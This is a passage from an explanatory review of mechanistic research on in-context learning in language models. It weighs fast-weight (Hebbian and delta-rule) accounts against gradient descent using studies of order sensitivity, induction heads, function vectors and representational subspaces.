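Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' version did. Shen and colleagues also tested optimisers that use small batches, and prompting was still more sensitive to order than these were. However, they measured the optimisers' sensitivity every 20 passes through the examples, and it fell as training continued. A single pass, the closest parallel to reading a prompt, could give a different result.

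Order sensitivity rules out few fast-weight mechanisms. The delta rule depends on order because it recalls the latest pair best, as the two-key example showed. A Hebbian sum does not depend on order if its keys and values are fixed. But in a language model, each token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it, so even layers with purely additive updates can respond to order.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next words. These were more similar between prompts with the same examples in different orders than between any of those prompts and the fine-tuned model. Their fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting. Its accuracy on four datasets was between 36% and 49% with eight examples, and between 65% and 75% with 512. The mismatch shows that prompting differs from this kind of fine-tuning, but Dai and colleagues used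 a different procedure, with a single pass.

### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence in the dispute is algebraic equivalence, which shows only that a description is possible. Dai and colleagues' formula also holds for an untrained model with linear attention, so it can't explain why a trained one learns in context.

Similar outputs are better evidence, but only when rival explanations predict different outputs. On an easy classification task, all good methods give mostly the same answers. A mismatch can be more informative if the comparison uses the right version of the rival method.

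Correlations between internal states show where a mechanism might be. They need strong baselines, as the scores of the untrained models demonstrate.

Causal intervention provides the strongest kind of evidence, because the researcher changes one part of the network and observes whether its answers change. It needs controls, since damage to almost any part may reduce accuracy. It usually identifies which part matters, but not which learning rule the network uses. For example, only attention carries information from the examples to the query in a Transformer, so blocking it would prevent in-context learning whether the model used a Hebbian rule, gradient descent or neither.

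### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, proposed a circuit for in-context learning. Suppose a story mentions Captain Ferreira and the word "Captain" later appears again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Ferreira" carries the mark "Captain". The induction head attends to the token with this mark, "Ferreira", and raises its probability as the next word.

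In fast-weight terms, "Captain" is the key and "Ferreira" is the value. The write is Hebbian-like because the association comes from the context and the model stores it without an error signal. As with all softmax attention, though, the model keeps the pair in a list instead of a fixed-size matrix.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads emerged in small attention-only models at the same time as in-context learning improved, and that removing these heads reduced in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Oddly, removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure, because when ordinary prediction gets worse, the context can help with more tokens.

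In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen the circuit by mixing short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, into ordinary training text. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for all versions. The added sequences made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. On 14 standard benchmarks, it averaged 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a model also trained on both forward and reverse copying.

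Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer that scored highest for induction. This reduced in-context learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. They conclude that the extra practice spread the activity over redundant heads. A circuit's activity therefore doesn't indicate how much the model depends on it.

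### Function vectors

In 2023, two groups, led by Todd and by Hendel, found that certain activations carry a compact description of the task in a prompt. Researchers can extract this description as a vector, called a "function vector" or "task vector", and add it to the model's activations when the prompt contains no examples. The model still performs the task, for instance by giving the capital when the prompt names a country.

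This intervention shows that the vector matters, but the result fits a fast-weight account less well. The slow weights already link Latvia to Riga, so the context only has to indicate the task, which requires no new key-value association.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed a model the same 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt to make the task unclear. They then replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correct answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

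The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap at all. But in most models, the top heads for one mechanism also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing heads for one mechanism while keeping the top heads for the other. They replaced the output of each removed head with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

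The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. The two research groups disagreed partly because they measured different abilities. Predicting later words in a text often requires retrieving a specific detail, while many few-shot tasks only require the model to recognise what to do.

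The control also matters for Sabry and Belz's result. They compared induction heads with random heads, so some of the harm could come from induction heads that also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads during training, and that none changed in the other direction. They speculate that copying from context helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

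### When a network stores and when it recognises

Language models contain both mechanisms, but their training data are too complicated for researchers to tell why. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, April 2026) studied the question in two-layer Transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a ten-state Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The researchers generated K chains before training, and the network had to predict the next state with no label showing which chain had produced the sequence.

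When K was large, the network formed a statistical induction head. It found all earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged the states that had followed them. This method also worked on new chains. If the current state was A, and its three earlier occurrences had been followed by B, C and B, the network predicted B with probability 2/3.

A Hebbian matrix can make the same prediction. If each state is a vector with a single 1, adding up the outer products of each state with the one before it gives a matrix of transition counts. Multiplying this matrix by the vector for A gives two for B and one for C, and dividing by three gives the probabilities. The delta rule, which corrects errors, would do worse here. With a step size of 0.5, it would favour C if the states that followed A came in the order B, B, C, even though B was twice as common.

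When K was small, the network memorised the chains in its slow weights and formed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and attention averaged these vectors over the sequence:

φ = average of λ(previous state, next state)

The final MLP combined φ with the current state to make the prediction. The vector φ acted as a task vector, since transferring it from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A made the network predict according to chain B. Linear decoders indicated that φ encoded how probable each memorised chain was, rather than the chain's transition probabilities.

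Two thresholds determined which mechanism appeared:

| Number of training chains | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorised the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Formed an induction head first, then memorised the chains with further training |
| Above about 7,000 | Kept the induction head |

The first threshold depends on how fast the circuits form relative to each other. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorisation takes longer when there are more of them. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain it was seeing made memorisation faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. With 94 chains, some training runs formed an induction head quickly and others never did, even though they differed only in their random starting weights.

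The second threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model, it rose with the size of φ and fell tenfold when the researchers removed one hidden layer from the final MLP. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long networks took to start memorising. Another estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorised, was about 5,000.

A task vector can also store new information. A chain with ten states has 100 transition probabilities, and the simplified model could handle new chains when φ had about 100 numbers and training was diverse enough. If λ were the outer product of the two states, written out as a list, φ would be the Hebbian count matrix divided by the length of the sequence. The distinction between a task vector and fast weights therefore depends on what the vector contains and how the network uses it.

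### Structure that forms in large language models

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The task was to find the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Accuracy rose from 74.6% with one example to 88.0% with 24.

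They identified a set of directions in the model's activity, called a subspace, whose structure stayed nearly the same from the middle layers onwards. They then corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the activity within this subspace. The table shows how much of the right answer's lost log-probability this recovered at the best layer.

| Corrupted part of the prompt | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
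| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9 |
| Words in the examples | 87.8 |
| Description in the query | 98.2 |

Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less. Keeping only the identified subspace preserved most of the model's performance, except in the final layers. Removing that subspace reduced performance but did not eliminate it, so the model has other ways to reach the answer. Attention heads in layers 17 to 40 gathered information from the examples, and later heads focused more on the query.

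This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, but it doesn't show that the model stored new associations there, because the model had already learned the words and their meanings in training. With more examples, the subspace also became more similar across prompts that used different examples. That suggests the examples helped the model use existing knowledge, since a record of the individual examples would differ from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues found similar effects on four other tasks, including naming antonyms and capitals, which also rely on knowledge from training.

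Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a task that does require new associations. They assigned 36 common words at random to the squares of a six-by-six grid and gave Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) a random walk on the grid of up to 1,024 words. The model learned to score neighbouring words higher than other words. It did so even on short walks that had not appeared in the context, which Hosseini and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't rely only on copying.

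Storing pairs of words could still explain this result. The grid has 120 possible steps, counting each direction separately, so a walk of 1,024 words contains each step eight or nine times on average. A memory of single steps would be enough to predict a new sequence of familiar steps.

A harder version had 16 hidden locations, each represented by four words of similar meaning. The model could predict a step between two words it had never seen together, as long as it had seen steps between other words for the same two locations. Exact copying can't do this, but a Hebbian memory might, because similar words could have overlapping keys and values, which would let one association influence another.

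Hosseini and colleagues also measured the path that the model's activity follows from one word to the next. As the context grew, this path became straighter in the middle layers, and its straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words. That correlation was calculated from averages at only five context lengths, and both straightness and scores rose with context length. In question-and-answer prompts, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer as examples accumulated, but it showed no consistent trend over the answers. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context.

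However, they made no causal interventions, so the evidence about the mechanism is correlational. Among these language-model studies, the random grid is the clearest case in which the context has to supply new associations. The strongest interventions on large models mostly used tasks that the models could already perform, which may not have required new associations.
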